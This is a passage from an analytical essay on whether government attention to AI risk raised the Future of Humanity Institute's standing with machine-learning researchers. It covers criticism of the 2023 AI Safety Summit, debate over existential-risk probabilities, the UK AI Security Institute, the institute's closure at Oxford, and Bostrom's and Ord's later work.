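This dispute could have hurt FHI's standing only if researchers connected the institute with the summit, and the most prominent complaints did not name FHI. In a reply to Max Tegmark, LeCun accused three company heads of lobbying and wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He mentioned Russell only as another of the few academics who believed in the doomsday scenarios. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, alleged "complete industry capture", as the institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* records. More than 100 civil society organisations signed an open letter that, according to Computer Weekly, called the summit a closed shop dominated by big technology firms.

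*Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, came closer to FHI. It blamed the summit's agenda on large technology companies and effective altruism, a movement Ord had helped found to seek the most effective ways to do good. It examined four people: Bengio, Paul Christiano, David Krueger and the investor Matt Clifford, who was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. It traced grants to Krueger from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder, and noted that Christiano had once advised the same foundation. It did not mention FHI, Bostrom or Ord.

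Three of those four people were ML researchers, so technical credentials did not protect them from the charge of capture. The Citizens called Bengio's credentials "unparalleled" but still questioned his laboratory's funding from Google. Bostrom would probably have faced the same questions if he had been in the room, whatever his discipline.

Other critics wrote about a school of thought. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, defined effective altruism and longtermism in a position paper on the debate. Longtermism is the view that people should give heavy weight to the far-future effects of their actions. FHI did much to develop it, so a researcher who disliked longtermism had an obvious reason to distrust FHI too. This is moderate evidence that policy access made the wider movement look like a lobby to some researchers. The evidence is weaker for FHI itself, because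 any damage came by association.

The companies have since become an even larger target for critics. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the people lobbying hardest for regulation were those with the most money and computing power. Critics feared that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could handle a complex certification process far more easily than start-ups or open-source developers, an argument in which the philosophers hardly figure.

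### An objection to the numbers

In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different case that did not depend on anyone's motives. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they asked what could make a probability of existential catastrophe believable to someone who doubted it.

The first obstacle is that there are no past cases to count, which was also the basis of Etzioni's joke about an "actuarial philosopher". Scientists can use physical theory for some rare events, such as an asteroid strike, but no comparable theory covers AI and the society that builds it. That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on such a judgement makes speculation look like measurement, and that governments should not base policy on these numbers. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide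 range of estimates and would help even if the risk were tiny. They also argue that restrictive policies are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk.

Aryeh Englander, a reader, replied on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would raise it. This is a good answer to the essay's claim about restrictions, but it doesn't address the criticism of the numbers.

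*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities on the grounds that people can be held to them, since others can check over time who forecasts AI progress well. Progress can be checked this way because it produces results every few months, but a good record on benchmark scores may not carry over to extinction, and nobody could check a forecast of extinction after the event.

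The objection applies directly to Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI. It applies less to Bostrom, who gave no probability in *Superintelligence*, and hardly at all to Cotton-Barratt, who told MPs that the experts were unsure and asked for research that would be useful in many different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that would be useful across different futures.

Their essay is also evidence that some researchers were not indifferent to the philosophers' arguments. Machine learning researchers had been free to ignore philosophers' probabilities, and most did. Once ministers began to take such estimates seriously, researchers who thought them worthless had a reason to explain why. Access to government therefore brought the arguments closer attention from some critics, but not necessarily more respect for the philosophers who made them.

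### Jobs for machine learning researchers

Governments also offered researchers work they wanted. Before the summit, Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute to test new models and study their risks. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body that already included Bengio, Christiano and Krueger. The Citizens treated those appointments as signs of capture, but the appointments also meant that AI safety had become government work for which ML skills were a qualification.

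The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its researchers test companies' models, often before release, and publish results and tools for others in the field to use, such as Inspect, free software for evaluating language models. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and Oxford, reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

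Former FHI staff had a part in this. Jade Leung, whom Sandberg pictures among the first members of FHI's governance programme, became the institute's chief technology officer and later also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Ough writes that FHI produced a generation of researchers and leaders who now work in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

There is strong evidence that government attention brought resources to AI safety as a field. ML researchers took jobs at the UK's AI Safety Institute, and their work appears in forms that colleagues can check. The evidence that this helped Bostrom or Ord is weak. Engineers who use Inspect, the institute's software for evaluating models, have little reason to think of Bostrom. It is also unclear how much FHI contributed to the institute's creation, because Sunak founded it after ChatGPT had made AI a major public issue, when company heads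 and famous scientists were asking governments to act.

The government had also found advisers who were more convincing to technical people. At the summit it announced that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. Jared Tanner, an Oxford professor of the mathematics of information, said that having "one of the leading technical experts" write it gave the report the accuracy and trust it needed. By late 2023, officials who might well have called FHI about extreme AI risks a few years earlier could call a Turing Award winner such as Bengio. Sceptical ML researchers would have found that choice much harder to object to.

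### Who was on the guest list

FHI is not on the official list of organisations at the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 bodies from academia and civil society, including several with close ties to the institute: the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was part of FHI until 2021; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had published *Future Proof*; the Future of Life Institute; and Open Philanthropy. The critics were there too, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

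FHI's absence from the list is weak evidence of a snub, because the list names only confirmed attendees and FHI may have been invited and declined. Someone from the institute could also have attended under the name of the University of Oxford, which is on the list. Places were limited too. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports Clifford saying beforehand that there would be around 100 attendees, because Bletchley Park was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting.

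It is better evidence of how the institute's place had changed. Bostrom still had access to policymakers, and MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee heard him on 24 October, eight days before the summit opened. But at the largest government meeting yet held on the subject he had made famous, FHI's former colleagues, allies and funder were represented under their own names. None of the 15 academics whose reactions the University of Oxford gathered afterwards came from FHI.

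### Other reasons for researchers to change their minds

It is hard to isolate the effect of government access by comparing FHI's reputation before and after, because other events happened around the same time. In the six months from November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an old racist email of Bostrom's became public, and eminent AI scientists began to warn of extinction. Any of these could have changed what ML researchers thought of the institute, and none had much to do with committee hearings.

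FTX mattered because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist who planned to give huge sums to longtermist causes. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022 many people in FHI's building, including some of its staff, were travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. When FTX failed and its customers learned that Bankman-Fried had misused their money, the scandal also damaged the reputations of effective altruism and FHI.

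Bostrom sent the email to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear that remark. In January 2023 he learned that a critic was about to publish the email, so he published it himself with an apology. He said he completely repudiated the email, but that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff and outsiders thought the apology insensitive, and critics of longtermism took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind the movement.

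The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. The suspension had kept him away from FHI and its staff for months during the AI debate's busiest period yet. The affair gave ML researchers a reason to avoid Bostrom that was unrelated to his argument or to government. A parliamentary committee still called him as a witness two months after his return.

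ChatGPT, by contrast, helped the argument because it let researchers and everyone else see how quickly AI was improving. It may have helped the philosophers less, since people no longer needed a thought experiment to take the subject seriously.

The surveys offer a little support for the view that researchers were indifferent to policy. Their support for AI safety work had already risen sharply by the summer of 2022 and barely changed over the following year, when governments began to take the issue seriously. This is moderate evidence that official attention did not change opinion across the field, though someone can hold a steady opinion of safety research while changing their mind about FHI. The evidence is weakest for certification, the idea that access to government raised the philosophers' standing among researchers. DeepMind's founder and Google took an interest in Bostrom before most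 of his parliamentary appearances, and nothing in the later record suggests that the appearances won him new admirers in machine learning.

### The closure of FHI

FHI's closure is a test of whether official invitations raised an academic group's standing within its university. If they reliably did, they should have helped FHI most within Oxford, where colleagues knew about them and the university could claim credit.

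FHI's government contacts did not help it enough within Oxford. A freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020, and Ough reports that the hiring freeze came as a shock to FHI late that year. The institute was then near the height of its influence on policy. *Future Proof* came out in 2021, and Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations the same year. For the 2021 assessment, Oxford submitted its case study on FHI's effect on AI policy under Philosophy, which credited the institute's policy work to the faculty that would not let it recruit freely.

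University administration also held back work that governments wanted. Jan Kulveit, who had led FHI's Covid-19 forecasting in the first wave, hoped to extend it to the whole world and warn countries about a second wave. A donor offered to fund the extension, but it never happened because part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers and the university found the grant too difficult to accept.

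In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its decline on "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, though its critics explained it differently. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation" by a bureaucracy too slow for an institute that wanted to move fast. An FHI administrator invented a joke unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

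Some of the sharpest criticism of FHI came from former insiders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough gives small examples, such as when FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his letter but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

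Sandberg accepted part of this criticism. His list of the institute's failures included investing too little in university politics and several times misjudging how other parts of Oxford would react to its messages.

Pressure from a powerful ally seems to have worsened FHI's position at Oxford. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. Nobody has described a minister or a committee intervening on FHI's behalf, but the episode suggests that outside support can look like interference to the people being pressed.

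In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the university closed FHI. According to Bostrom, it said that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted this account. In its public statement, it referred only to a regular review of the best structures for research, and recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

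The dates support the administrative explanation over scandal. The freeze began about two years before FTX failed and more than two years before the email became public, so neither event can have started the decline, though they may have given Oxford less reason to rescue the institute. Disagreement about what counts as good work was probably a more fundamental problem than either the paperwork or the scandals. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was heavily cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar group in the same faculty whose work looked more like ordinary academic research, outlived FHI.

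The people who closed FHI were philosophers and administrators, so this is only indirect evidence about ML researchers. But it shows that policy access may count for little with academics who judge one another by different work. The hiring freeze may also have hurt FHI's chances of being heard in machine learning, because the unspent part of Open Philanthropy's grant could have paid for more technical researchers.

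### Bostrom and Ord after Oxford's institute

Bostrom left Oxford and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small non-profit. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after superintelligence has gone well, and told Ough it might be his last, because books take years and he thought time was short. He has since written papers. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies develop general AI under government oversight while investors from all over the world own shares in them, so that many countries have a stake in the result.

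Another paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), makes it harder to portray Bostrom as a lobbyist for stopping AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die of something unless medicine improves enormously. On that view, a long delay would also lead to deaths. An ML researcher who knows Bostrom only for his warnings of doom might be surprised that he takes those deaths into account.

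Ord stayed in Oxford and works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. As far as the public record shows, neither man holds a government post. Their best-documented meetings with ministers' advisers and parliamentary committees took place before FHI closed. Governments and companies can now consult the two men's former colleagues, such as Leung and Dafoe.

Some of Ord's recent work is much closer to machine learning than *The Precipice* was. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) he used METR's test results to ask why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. He suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the length of the task measured by how long a skilled person would need. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

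0.5^(t/h)

An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. ML researchers can check these predictions against the performance of any new agent, which they could not do with Ord's estimate of one in ten.
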